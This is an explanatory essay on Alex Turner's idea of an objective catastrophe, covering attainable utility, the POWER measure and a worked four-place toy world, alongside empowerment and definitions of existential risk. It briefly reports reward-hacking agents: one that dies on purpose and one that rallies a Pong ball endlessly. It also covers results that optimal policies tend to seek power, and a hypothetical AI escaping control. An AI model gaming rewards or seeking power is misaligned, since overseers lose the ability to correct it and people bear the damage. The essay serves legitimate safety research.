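# Objective catastrophes: events that destroy many agents' ability to achieve their goals

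## Agents, goals and what an agent can attain

An objective catastrophe, as Alex Turner defined it in 2020, is an event that destroys many agents' ability to get what they want, whatever that is. The idea comes from computer science. Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, was studying how to stop an artificial agent from doing lasting damage when its designers have given it the wrong instructions. He came to think that he should measure what agents can still bring about rather than how much an event breaks or moves.

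*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a robotic factory assistant whose designers gave it a faulty instruction. If the robot merely goes to the wrong place, the designers can fix the instruction and little is lost. But if it breaks an expensive machine, fixing the instruction won't repair the machine, and the robot will no longer have what it needs to achieve the corrected goal.

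Turner and colleagues think designers often cannot be expected to get the instruction right the first time, because they run short of time, make errors, or do not know how desirable one outcome is compared with another. They cite a program that learned to die on purpose before it entered a video game level where points were harder to score, and another that batted a Pong ball back and forth indefinitely because the learned model that handed out its rewards mistakenly scored this well. They also draw on a more general explanation from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, which says that a goal covering one aspect of a situation implicitly gives everything else no value, so an agent may wreck the rest for a tiny gain on the task.

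So they treat writing instructions as a game with many rounds. The designers supply a goal, the agent plans how best to pursue it and starts, the designers see what goes wrong and supply a better goal, and so on. They judge the agent by how well it does by the *correct* goal over the whole game, and its regret is how far it falls short of the best possible result. An early error does little harm if the later rounds are still worth playing, but a broken machine can make them worthless. We can see this without knowing the correct goal, because the machine could have made several kinds of widget. Losing it gets in the way of many goals, probably including the one the designers should have written down.

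### States, policies and rewards

Quantifying any of this requires a model, and Turner and colleagues use the standard one in the field, the Markov decision process. An *agent* is whatever makes the choices, such as a robot, a program or a person. At each step the world is in some *state*, a full description of the situation at that moment (in the factory, where the robot stands and which machines work). The agent picks an *action*, and the state and action together determine the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent an action for every state it might be in.

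A *goal*, or reward function, is a rule that gives each state a number, its reward, which the agent tries to accumulate over time. Turner and colleagues let the reward depend on the action as well, but states are enough for what follows. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 one step from now, 0.81 two steps from now, and about 0.35 ten steps from now. Discounting also keeps the total finite when rewards continue forever. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

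The *attainable utility* of a goal is the most discounted reward that an agent could obtain for that goal, starting from its present situation. Turner and colleagues identify it with a quantity that the field already had, the optimal value function. For a goal R and a state s:

V∗_R(s) = the maximum, over all policies, of the expected value of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, where s₀ = s

Here s₀ is the agent's current state, s₁ is the state one step later, and so on. The star indicates the value under the best policy. The word "expected" matters only when chance is involved.

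Because of the maximum, attainable utility measures what the agent could achieve, not what it will achieve. A reader of Turner's wondered how this differs from expected utility, since the two should be close for an agent that expects to do its best. They do coincide for the goal the agent is pursuing well, but the agent also has an attainable utility for every other goal, including goals that nobody has given it yet. For example, the factory robot that is busy with the wrong task has some ability to do the right one. The designers will depend on that ability once they notice their mistake, and they can't infer it from the robot's score on its current task.

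### The four-place world

We can illustrate the numbers with a small invented world that has a hub, H, and four outer places, A, B, C and D. From H, an agent can stay or go to any outer place. From A, B or C, it can stay or return to H. An agent that enters D can never leave. Every move takes one step and always succeeds. There are four goals, one for each outer place. Each goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends in the corresponding place and 0 for every step elsewhere. The discount factor is 0.9.

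For goal A, an agent already in A does best by staying. It collects 1 now, 0.9 on the next step, 0.81 on the one after, and so on, for a total of 10. An agent at the hub does best by moving to A immediately. It collects nothing on the present step and starts collecting one step later, so its total is 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent in B has to pass through the hub, so it starts collecting two steps later and its total is 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. An agent in D cannot reach A under any policy, so its attainable utility is 0.

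The other goals work the same way, with the places swapped:

| The agent stands in | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C | Goal D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| A | 10 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| B | 8.1 | 10 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| C | 8.1 | 8.1 | 10 | 8.1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An agent that stays at the hub forever earns nothing under any goal, but its attainable utility is 9 for all four goals. When it moves from the hub into A, its attainable utility rises from 9 to 10 for goal A and falls from 9 to 8.1 for the other three. Turner and colleagues give everyday examples of this kind of decrease, such as someone who goes hiking and can no longer reach the airport as quickly. In the bottom row, by contrast, the dead end is the best place in the world for an agent with goal D but leaves an agent with any other goal unable to attain anything.

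The factory mistake can be described in this world. Suppose that a robot starts at the hub and that its designers want goal A but mistakenly give it goal B. They notice the mistake when the robot arrives at B, and they switch it to goal A. It goes back through the hub and reaches A three steps after the start, for a total of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. With goal A from the outset, the total would have been 9, so the regret is 1.71. If the designers take ten steps longer to notice, the total drops to about 2.5, so it matters how quickly they correct the mistake. If they mistakenly give the robot goal D instead, then once it walks into D, the total for goal A is 0 and the regret is 9, however quickly they respond.

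Researchers often attach such figures to actions instead of states, and call them Q-values. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Turner for the podcast AXRP (2021), explained the Q-value of an action in a given state as a measure of how well you can achieve your goal if you take that action there. For goal A, the Q-values at the hub are 9 for going to A, 8.1 for staying, 7.29 for going to B or C, and 0 for going to D. The hub's attainable utility for goal A is the largest of these, 9. The figure for the robot's first mistake was also 7.29, because that is the most an agent can still attain for goal A after a first step to B.

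These numbers could mislead because they depend heavily on the discount factor. At γ = 0.5, the values for goal A would be 2 in A, 1 at the hub, 0.5 from B or C and 0 from D, so a detour looks like a serious loss. At γ = 0.996, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, they would be 250, 249, about 248 and 0. A detour then makes little difference to the agent, but the dead end is as bad as before. Turner and colleagues also found in their trials that low discount factors made attainable utilities sensitive to the agent's immediate surroundings.

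The other is that rewards have no natural unit or zero. If goal A gave a reward of 5 per step instead of 1, an agent would behave the same way, but its attainable utility at the hub would be 45. If goal A gave an extra 1 in every state, including D, behaviour would again be unchanged, but each value would rise by 10, so the value at D would be 10 instead of 0. The difference between the hub and D would still be 9. A single attainable utility therefore means little by itself, and so does a comparison between goals whose rewards are in different units. The change in attainable utility for one goal from one situation to another is informative, as long as the scale is held fixed. In the four-place world, all the goals give rewards on the same scale, so one can also compare the columns of the table.

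A deeper doubt is whether real agents have goals of this form. Turner came to share this doubt, at least in part, and told Filan that people and their goals are not necessarily well modelled as maximising an objective. He said that everyone trivially maximises something, since one can always write down a function that gives 1 to the actual history of the universe and 0 to every other, but that such a function is useless as a description of what anyone wants. Attainable utility is therefore an exact quantity for a robot with a programmed reward function, but an idealisation for a person. The idealisation is still usable as long as it makes sense to ask how well someone could do at something from their current position, and it does for most of what people care about.

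### Where the idea came from

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, the first version of the factory-robot paper, appeared on 26 February 2019. It proposed an impact measure, a penalty added to an agent's objective to discourage large unwanted effects. The penalty tracked the agent's own attainable utilities. The method did well on small test problems, but Turner later told AXRP that when he wrote the paper he had no formal explanation for why protecting an agent's ability to pursue random goals should protect anything people care about.

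Turner took up the underlying question of what an impact measure ought to measure in a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, where he writes as TurnTrout. *Reframing Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019) began with three questions: why some things seem like really big deals to us, whether most agents best achieve their goals by seeking power, and how to avert catastrophic incentives in utility-maximising agents. The series ran into 2020. Its first part covers what impact is, its second how agents affect one another, and its third how to build a penalty on impact into an agent.

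According to the first part, people feel an impact when they change their beliefs about how well they can get what they want. Turner put it in those words in the discussion under *Attainable Utility Theory*, one of the early posts. A reader there tested the idea on a taxi driver who does not care where he drives. When a passenger names an address, the driver's plans for the next half hour change completely. Turner replied that the driver has learned something but has not been affected in the sense he meant, because the driver can get what he wants just as well as before.

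Another reader complained that the claim was close to a tautology. Turner agreed that it was one, but said the problem was that little of the earlier work had acknowledged it. Researchers had looked for what big deals have in common and had settled on examples such as vases that a robot should not break, or on limits to how far the state of the world may change. On Turner's account, a broken vase matters because it leaves someone unable to do something they could do before. His 2022 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives a more everyday example than the factory, in which a robot crossing a room kicks a credit card under the fridge because nobody thought to penalise kicking credit cards. The change is trivial when measured by weight or distance, and the card is still intact, but its owner cannot pay with it until someone moves the fridge.

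## The definition of an objective catastrophe

Losing a credit card is a nuisance to nearly everyone, because it can pay for almost anything. Other losses matter only to someone with a particular goal. Turner separated the two in *Value Impact*, an early post in his series, using an invented robot called XYZ. XYZ is a Pebblehoarder from the planet Pebblia and cares about collections of pebbles. When all the pebbles turn into blocks of obsidian, which Pebblehoarders consider worthless, XYZ loses everything it cared about. A human visitor would only be puzzled. But if people on Earth learn that humans are being tortured on a distant planet, they want to help, while XYZ does not care.

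Turner then has an asteroid hit Earth. If XYZ is on Earth at the time, its unusual goal makes no difference, because it can't hoard pebbles once it is destroyed, just as humans can't raise children once they are dead. He concludes that the impact of an event has two parts. *Value impact* matters to agents with particular goals, and *objective impact* matters to agents in general. Many events have both. Someone who gets a promotion may want the new position for its own sake, which is value impact, and will also have more money, which is objective impact because money is useful for many goals.

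Turner applied the same division to disasters in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (2020). An event is a catastrophe for you if it destroys your ability to get what you want. An *objective catastrophe* is an event, such as the asteroid, that does this to "a lot of agents". He illustrated this with humans, AI systems and trout. Before the asteroid, all three can survive and look at blue things, and the humans and AI systems can also build red cubes. Afterwards, none of them can do any of these things. The change from pebbles to obsidian is a *value-specific catastrophe*, which ruins one goal, or a few similar ones, and leaves most others intact.

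"Objective" here means that the loss does not depend on the agent's goal, though it can depend on where and when the agent lives. Finding $100 is useful to an agent in that place and time with almost any goal, but it does nothing for people elsewhere. Similarly, a Pebblehoarder on Pebblia would not mind the asteroid hitting Earth. In *Deducing Impact*, Turner (2019) gives the example of the sun exploding, which matters to almost any agent on Earth but not to an alien under another star. He adds that impact is comparative, so people who had grown up expecting the sun to explode would think it a very big deal to learn that it won't.

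To make the definition exact, we need to know where the agents are, what they could do before and after the event, and which goals we are considering.

### Averaging over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, provide a suitable measure, which they call POWER. They start from a view in philosophy on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Since attainable utility measures an agent's ability to achieve one goal, they take an average over many:

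POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V∗_R(s) − R(s)] over a stated distribution of goals R

The distribution gives each possible goal a weight. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present step, because the agent gets it whatever it does. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps POWER from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. It also puts POWER on the scale of a single step's reward, so an agent that can reach the best place for any goal in one step and stay there has a POWER equal to the best reward averaged over goals.

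In the four-place world, γ is 0.9 and the factor is 1/9. We give the four goals equal weight. At the hub, the attainable utility is 9 for every goal and the present reward is 0, so POWER is 9 × 1/9 = 1. In D, goals A, B and C contribute 0. Goal D contributes 9, which is its attainable utility of 10 minus the present reward of 1. The average over the four goals is 2.25, so POWER is 2.25 × 1/9 = 0.25.

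An agent that falls from the hub into D therefore loses three quarters of its POWER. Its attainable utility falls to zero for three of the goals and rises from 9 to 10 for goal D. The extra 1 is the reward for the present step, which POWER excludes, so goal D contributes the same amount at the hub and in D.

POWER is also less sensitive to the discount factor than the attainable utilities are. At γ = 0.5 or γ = 0.996, it is still 1 at the hub and 0.25 in D. In A, from which an agent can return, it is (1 + 3γ)/4, or 0.625 at γ = 0.5, 0.925 at γ = 0.9 and 0.997 at γ = 0.996. Turner and colleagues prove that whenever an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. At γ = 0.9, that limit is 0.1, and the actual difference between the hub and A is 0.075.

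A value-specific catastrophe harms agents with some goals but not others. Suppose a rockfall closes A to an agent at the hub. For goal A, the agent's attainable utility drops from 9 to 0, the same as if it had fallen into D. For the other three goals, nothing changes, so POWER falls only from 1 to 0.75. An agent with goal A loses equally in both disasters, so we can't tell them apart from that agent's loss alone.

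These figures depend on the distribution over goals. If each of the five states gets an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, POWER at the hub is 5/6, the average of the highest of five draws, because the agent can go to the best state. In D the agent has to take the one reward there, which averages 1/2. The fall is smaller than before because a random goal usually gives some reward even in the dead end. If all the weight is on goal D, POWER is 1 in both places, so moving to D loses nothing.

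Turner and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity, and respond by taking a distribution and reshuffling which states get which rewards. For example, goal D rewards a single place, and moving that reward around gives five goals, one for each place including the hub. The hub has more POWER than D for four of these goals, and the same amount for the fifth. They prove that for any bounded distribution, the reshufflings that favour D never outnumber those that favour the hub, because anything an agent can do in D, which is only to stay, it can also do at the hub. This result counts every reshuffling equally, and they caution that some goals may be much more likely than others in practice.

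### Other ways to measure options

Turner's wording refers to "a lot of agents", which sounds more like a share than an average, and the two measures can give different results. Suppose that goal D gives 30 per step instead of 1, and that an agent in A falls into D. For three of the four goals, A, B and C, the agent loses everything. But POWER rises from 7.45 to 7.5, because an agent with goal D can now collect the 30 immediately instead of two steps from now.

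The share of goals ruined avoids this problem, since a large reward counts no more than a small one. However, we must decide how large a loss has to be to ruin a goal. An agent that walks from the hub into A loses a little attainable utility for three goals out of four, so if any loss counted, the walk would score the same as a fall into the dead end. If a goal is ruined only when it loses at least half of its attainable utility, the walk ruins no goals and the fall ruins three.

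We could also ignore goals and count the options. Economists have studied how to compare menus of options by the freedom they offer. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) starts from three plausible principles. All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, two options offer more than one of them alone, and adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which ranks higher. Together, these imply that we must rank menus by their number of options. For instance, a menu with only A ties with a menu with only B. Adding C to both preserves the tie, and repeating this step shows that menus of equal size always tie. Pattanaik and Xu called this way of ranking menus naive.

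Counting the places within reach gives a sensible answer in the four-place world, but not if we divide D into a hundred identical cells and let the agent move among them. In the original world, an agent can reach five places from the hub and one from D. After the division, it can reach 104 from the hub and 100 from D, so the fall appears to remove less than 4 percent of the agent's options, even though goals A, B and C are as ruined as before. And an event that destroyed 99 of the cells would remove almost all of the places within reach without harming any of the four goals.

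Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, considers counting profoundly arbitrary for this sort of reason, and surveys ways of bringing preferences back in. His example is Jill, a graduate who doesn't yet know whether she will prefer teaching or civil engineering. Until she knows, a menu with both careers is worth more to her than a menu with only one. One test ranks a menu at least as high as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's best option under every preference she might have. By this test the hub ranks above D if we ignore the step it takes to get anywhere, because its menu includes D and everything else. The test doesn't rank two menus if some of her possible preferences favor one and some favor the other.

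Kenneth Arrow's 1995 proposal, which Foster also describes, always gives an answer. It assigns a probability to each preference, finds the value of the best option under each, and takes the average. POWER is very close to this, but its options are whole courses of future events, with discounting for delay. Foster notes that when every possible preference is equally likely, Arrow's measure can reduce to counting the options. Similarly, with random rewards, the 5/6 at the hub came from having five places to choose from.

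Empowerment also leaves goals out, but it uses information instead of a count. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) define it in *Empowerment* as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and its later sensor readings, which is the most information, in bits, that the choice of actions could carry to those readings. An agent has high empowerment if it can affect many things and perceive the effects. When nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can bring about. An agent at the hub can bring about five outcomes in one step, which gives 2.32 bits, while an agent at D can bring about only one, which gives 0.

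| The agent stands in | POWER | Goals that lose at least half, compared with the hub | Places within reach | One-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | none | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| A | 0.925 | none | 5 | 1 bit |
| D | 0.25 | 3 of 4 | 1 | 0 bits |

In A, empowerment is 1 bit if we look one step ahead and 2.32 bits at two steps, because the agent can then be in any of the five places. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of horizon is arbitrary and ignores how much the agent discounts the future. They also construct a small environment where empowerment alternates between two values as the horizon grows and never converges.

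A more serious problem is that an agent can have a great deal of influence over things that don't matter to it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that controls what a person can operate. The person has one of four goals and three steps to act. Under one setting, the robot blocks every goal but leaves the person a board with seven switches. The person can flip one switch or do nothing at each step, which gives eight choices per step and 9 bits of empowerment over three steps. Under the other setting, the switches do nothing and the person can attain any of the four goals, but empowerment is only about 3.7 bits. If we measured catastrophes by lost empowerment, blocking every goal would count as an improvement.

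This case was constructed to make a point. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 50,000 random states in which every outcome was a possible goal, so that no influence was wasted. Empowerment and a score based on how well the person could attain the goals ranked these states in fairly similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.58. Empowerment is thus a reasonable rough guide when most of what an agent can affect is relevant to some goal. But the goal-based score, like POWER, requires someone to list the goals, and they note that a different list gives different numbers.

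### How many agents are "many"?

One reader of *Value Impact* doubted that the two kinds of impact were robustly distinct, since Turner gave no rule for telling them apart. Turner took this as a question about events that matter to 50, 10, or 0.01 percent of agents. He answered that any natural event affects either a very low or a very high percentage, and that getting something in between would require a contrived rule, such as shutting off every agent whose encoded goal starts with 0. He therefore declined to draw an exact line and expected the distinction to be obvious most of the time.

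The mathematics doesn't guarantee this. In the four-place world, rockfalls could close one, two or three of the outer places and ruin 25, 50 or 75 percent of the goals. Turner's answer is a claim about the real world, and the best reason to believe it is that very different goals have the same requirements. Another reader traced objective impact to aims such as staying alive and acquiring resources, which help with almost anything. An event that kills people or destroys their resources therefore interferes with nearly every goal, while a change to pebbles affects hardly any.

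Still, some events in the same discussion fall in the middle of the range. A reader described getting into a PhD program at Berkeley, which mattered to him because he could learn more about AI alignment and spend time with friends nearby. Many other people, though not all, would value these benefits. He compared it to a non-transferable $100 voucher for a video game shop. On a larger scale, a disaster that permanently ended air travel would ruin some people's plans, hinder many more and leave others unaffected. Turner's answer works well for an asteroid, but whether a disaster like this one counts as an objective catastrophe depends on where someone sets the threshold.

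An event can also ruin many goals without affecting many agents. Suppose that 97 out of 100 agents in the four-place world have goal D. If all 100 fall into the dead end, three of the four goals become impossible, but only three agents can't achieve their goals. POWER falls from 1 to 0.97 if each goal is weighted by the share of agents who have it, and from 1 to 0.25 if the goals are weighted equally. Turner's wording refers to agents, which suggests weighting by share. But a designer who doesn't know what the agents want, or who expects their goals to change, has good reason to use equal weights.

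An event can also affect only one kind of agent, whatever that agent's goals. *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* considers a trauma that leaves humans unable to get what they want but leaves trout and AI systems unaffected. Turner argues that this trauma is not value-specific, because the traumatised humans would also be bad at building red cubes, looking reliably at blue things and surviving. They have lost their ability to achieve goals in general, including goals they never had. Whether all of humanity counts as "a lot of agents" is again a question about the threshold.

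The trauma also shows that an agent can lose an ability even if the world outside it stays the same. The standard formula for POWER assumes that an agent will find the best policy for any goal, and Turner and colleagues admit that this leads to some odd results. For example, there is a policy under which you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. So they offer a variant that uses, roughly, the best policy the agent knows about for each goal. If an agent at the hub has never learned how to get to B or C, its POWER on this variant is 0.5, and it loses 0.25 instead of 0.75 by falling into D. An event that wiped out knowledge but left every route open would lower POWER on the variant but not on the standard measure.

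### Which goals count?

An agent that considers every outcome equally good loses nothing in an objective catastrophe, because its attainable utility is the same before the asteroid as after it. Turner raises this case in *Value Impact* and sets it aside. He says that humans are not like this, that we are unlikely to build or meet such agents because they wouldn't do much, and that they would be rare under any reasonable distribution of goals. If we add to the four-place world a fifth goal that gives 1 in every state, POWER at the hub is still 1, and POWER in D is 0.4 instead of 0.25. Indifferent agents reduce the average loss, but they cannot turn it into a gain because their own attainable utility doesn't change.

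Other agents lose everything from events that we would consider harmless. As Turner says in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, anything could be a catastrophe for some goal. His examples are an agent that finds value only in universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe, and one for which all value disappears if humans lose to an AI at Go even once. (To write such a goal as a number for each state, the state would have to record whether the event has already happened.) The definition needs more than one victim to exclude events like tying a shoe, which are catastrophic for few goals.

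Turner believes most goals are not easily ruined, because they offer several ways to accumulate reward. He thinks people, too, can usually build something they value if they still have energy, resources, time and competence. This holds even though our values are complicated, and a future that left out just one of them, such as our dislike of endless repetition, might be dreadful. One reason is that much of what we care about adds up over time and space, so a bad event in one place doesn't stop us from doing good in another. Another is that we tend to care more about the universe than about its exact history. He infers that most human catastrophes are objective catastrophes.

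Turner had written that it was unrealistic for a single past event to partly ruin the universe for us forever. A commenter replied that people do feel this way about extreme suffering and about events such as the Holocaust. For some people, such losses might be so large that no realistic future could outweigh them. This seems right as a description of how people judge history as a whole, but it does less to weaken Turner's claim about ability. A past horror lowers the total for every possible future by the same amount, so the gap between a good future and a bad one is unchanged. The agent in Turner's example, by contrast, has nothing left to gain or lose after someone ties a shoe.

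The definition also has to specify the agents' environment. Turner uses cash as an example of something useful to agents in general, but a reader of *Value Impact* pointed out that it would be useless on Pebblia if the economy there ran on swapping pebbles. Staying alive is useful nearly everywhere, whereas cash is useful only among people who accept it. Turner agreed that resources matter because of how they affect future possibilities, and that this depends heavily on context. POWER accounts for this because it measures what an agent can do from a particular state of a particular world. Wiping out everyone's cash savings could be an objective catastrophe in a modern city and do no harm on Pebblia, even if the agents in both places had the same goals.

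### Does an asteroid prevent torture?

Another objection concerns negative goals, or goals of avoiding something. A commenter on *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* observed that an asteroid strike isn't bad by every standard humans care about, because it prevents torture very effectively. The commenter thought it would also serve almost every other negative goal. If so, the strike could help as many goals as it hinders, and it would be hard to say that the harm doesn't depend on one's goal.

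We can test this by reversing the four goals, so that each gives −1 for every step the agent spends in the corresponding place and 0 for every step elsewhere. An agent at the hub can stay there forever, so its attainable utility is 0 for each reversed goal. In D, its attainable utility is still 0 for the reversed goals A, B and C, but it is −10 for the reversed goal D, because the agent can't leave and gets −1 at every step. The average falls from 0 at the hub to −2.5 in D.

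The dead end does not help with any of the reversed goals. An agent in D will never enter A, but an agent at the hub could also have stayed out of A. Across the four original goals and the four reversed ones, the average attainable utility falls from 4.5 to 0. So the reversed goals do not cancel the loss, contrary to the commenter's argument.

The objection still holds when the agent could not have prevented the evil. Suppose that torture goes on throughout the world and would stop only if the agent were in the dead end D, where everything else has stopped too, and that only an outside event such as the asteroid can put the agent there. An agent whose goal is to end the torture gets −1 per step in H, A, B and C, and 0 in D. Its attainable utility at the hub is −10, since it can do nothing about the torture, and the event raises this to 0. If the agent could enter D by itself, its attainable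 utility at the hub would be −1, and the event would raise it by only 1, the penalty for the one step it takes to reach D.

The real world resembles the version in which the agent is powerless. Nobody can stop all torture, so an asteroid that killed everyone would raise the attainable utility of someone who cares only about stopping torture. The commenter is right about this. The commenter had imagined that an AI designed to make everything as bad as possible was about to escape, and that the only way to stop it was to release another AI that would turn the world into paperclips. Turner accepted that releasing the second AI would be the better choice, even though it would certainly cause a catastrophe. He replied that an event can be a catastrophe without being the worst possible, just as an outcome can be good without being the best possible.

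The effect of such goals on the average depends on how common they are. Suppose every agent at the hub has either one of the original goals (A, B or C) or the goal of ending a torture it can't prevent. Each agent in the first group loses 9 from the event, and each agent in the second group gains 10. The average would rise only if more than 9 in 19 agents, or about 47 percent, were in the second group.

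## Physical harm, lost value and lost options compared

An asteroid strike takes away almost everyone's options, but it also moves a vast amount of matter, kills people and destroys things of value. Someone could call it a catastrophe for any of these reasons. These effects usually occur together, so to decide which one makes an event a catastrophe, we need cases where only some of them occur.

### Is impact about the state of the world?

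Turner started with physical change because he had relied on it himself. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), he argues against the assumption that an event has a large impact if it leaves the world in a very different state. We could measure that difference by how far particles move, or by how many objects turn into objects of another kind. Turner had proposed a measure based on kinds of object in early 2018. He later spent three minutes listing cases it got wrong: losing your keys, failing a critical test, losing your sight and having your heart broken. All of these can matter a great deal even though hardly any objects change kind.

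He first distinguishes what impact depends on from what it is about. A calculator's output depends on the physical state of the world, but the calculation isn't about that state. Similarly, something must be physically different for anything to feel like a big deal, but many physical differences don't feel like one.

A person's *ontology* consists of the kinds of things they think the world contains, such as cars, wheels or oxygen molecules. If our sense of impact responded directly to the details of the world's state, it would either change along with our ontology or stay fixed.

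If our sense of impact depended on what we believe things consist of, confusion about what they consist of should also confuse that sense. Turner asks readers to imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus while having no idea what anything consists of, though they can still go about their day. They then imagine getting the same bonus with their usual knowledge. He predicts that the bonus will feel the same in both cases.

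If our sense of impact were fixed, an ontological crisis should not change it. Someone in such a crisis might read a physics textbook, decide that there are only particles, and conclude that love can't exist. On Turner's account, this person should become very unsure about what is a big deal, because they no longer know whether there is anything they want to attain. Turner had gone through a similar crisis two years earlier and vividly remembered that uncertainty, which went away when the crisis ended.

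Lastly, he imagines someone jumbling stars that we can never reach. This changes the world enormously, but it doesn't matter to us. He concludes that impact happens to agents and not to the world itself.

This evidence is all introspective, and some of it relies on one man's memory. Turner allowed that some of his conclusions might hold only for people like him. Daniel Filan, commenting on the post, thought it would be better to collect situations where an AI system might do something undesirable and look for what they have in common than to analyse the English word "impact". Turner replied that he used intuitions mainly to explain the idea, and that he would have worked from test cases if the intuitions had been misleading. He also conceded that nobody had proposed the state-based measures as theories of human intuition.

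In the bonus example, Turner's imagined person has forgotten physics but must still know what money is to go about their day. The example therefore counts against the view that impact is about particles, but not against the view that it is about everyday things like bank balances. That second view still doesn't explain why a change in a bank balance should matter more than a change in the colour of a vase.

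Kaj Sotala, a researcher who commented on the post, explained the crisis differently. He suspected that people's core values survive most crises because these values are feelings, such as feeling safe or loved. A crisis, he thought, disrupts only people's ideas about how to get those feelings, and they can form new ideas that serve the same values. He compared this to American property law, under which landowners once controlled everything above their land "to an indefinite extent, upwards". When aeroplanes made this unworkable, Congress declared the airways public, and people revised their concept of ownership to suit what they already cared about. Turner liked this explanation but didn't see how someone could ask which worldview would fulfil their values while those values seemed undefined. Under either explanation, the crisis is evidence only against theories of impact that leave values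 out.

Another reader disagreed about the stars and asked how anyone knows that the change is huge. It is huge when measured in kilometres, but zero on a measure that ignores whatever nobody can reach or observe. However, the second measure already refers to agents, which is what Turner wanted to show.

Distant stars are unimportant to us mainly because hardly anyone cares how they are arranged, not because they are out of reach. People on Earth may be equally unable to reach a planet where humans are being tortured, but they would still think the torture was a very big deal. Attainable utility gives the right answer in both cases because it includes rewards from things the agent can't influence. "Ability to get what we want" is therefore a loose description of it, since our attainable utility falls when the torture starts even though we can do everything we could do before.

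### Reachable states

A defender of world states can accept much of this and say that impact is a change in which states we can reach. In Sotala's example, it makes little difference whether a stack of money fifty steps away is to your left or your right, and moving a stack from the moon to Alpha Centauri makes no difference, because you couldn't get it before either. A view based on reachable states therefore explains the stars as well as Turner's does.

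This defender has to weight reachable states by how much we care about them to explain why some matter more than others. Turner anticipated this and called it his own theory "with extra steps". He is right about simple goals in the four-place world. For goal A, all the weight is on place A, and discounting for the one step from the hub gives 9, which is the attainable utility.

But suppose a goal gives 1 per step in A and also 1 per step in B. Attainable utility at the hub is still 9, because the agent can't be in both places at once. Adding up the reachable places by weight gives 18. A rockfall that closes A then halves the sum to 9, while attainable utility stays at 9 because B is just as good. The two theories agree on every case only if the defender attaches the weights to whole courses of events and looks for the best one. Turner's argument therefore defeats measures of world state that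 leave out what agents care about, but it gives no reason to avoid describing the world in states, and he describes it that way in his own mathematics.

A commenter called riceissa pointed out a practical advantage of measuring physical change. An AI system could calculate how much it has changed the world without knowing what people want, but it would need a detailed understanding of human values and concepts to calculate its impact on people's attainable utility. Turner answered that he was describing what people find impactful and had not yet said what designers should build. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, added that small errors about human goals might do less damage in a penalty than in the main objective.

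### From extinction to lost potential

We can also measure physical harm by its victims. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys definitions of the worst disasters, beginning with the extinction of the human species. She finds that this definition needs several changes. Humanity will die out eventually whatever happens, so only premature extinction should count. Human extinction need not be a disaster if our descendants evolve into another species or flourish on other planets, but the survival of unrelated aliens would not make up for our loss. She arrives at "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

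Even with these repairs, the definition leaves out disasters that people survive with far worse prospects, which could be similarly bad. A nuclear war might reduce the survivors to subsistence, with no recovery. A dictatorship with advanced technology might take permanent control of the world and keep most people in misery. Climate change might permanently lower the number of people the Earth can support.

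Most writers therefore define these disasters by lost potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or "the permanent and drastic destruction of ...". Toby Ord's 2020 definition, which Greaves quotes, is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord doesn't list extinction separately because an extinct humanity has no potential.

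Bostrom classifies risks by how many people they affect and how badly. An existential risk has to be crushing, which means that it causes death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life, and it has to affect almost all future generations. The world wars don't qualify, and they are barely visible on a graph of world population. He lists four ways to fail:

- *Human extinction:* humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity, which is nearly the greatest productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly attain.
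- *Permanent stagnation:* humanity survives but never gets that far, perhaps because civilisation collapses and doesn't recover.
- *Flawed realisation:* humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is dismal and can't be put right.
- *Subsequent ruination:* humanity reaches it with good prospects and later ruins them.

Technological maturity resembles a measure of a whole civilisation's options, so permanent stagnation is close to what Turner has in mind. Flawed realisation is not, because a civilisation could have almost unlimited control over nature and still suffer an existential catastrophe if it had settled on a terrible future. Bostrom's definition concerns humanity's potential for *desirable* development, so it also doesn't count the fates of other agents. If an asteroid destroyed Pebblia, this would be an objective catastrophe for the agents there, but humanity's potential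 would be intact.

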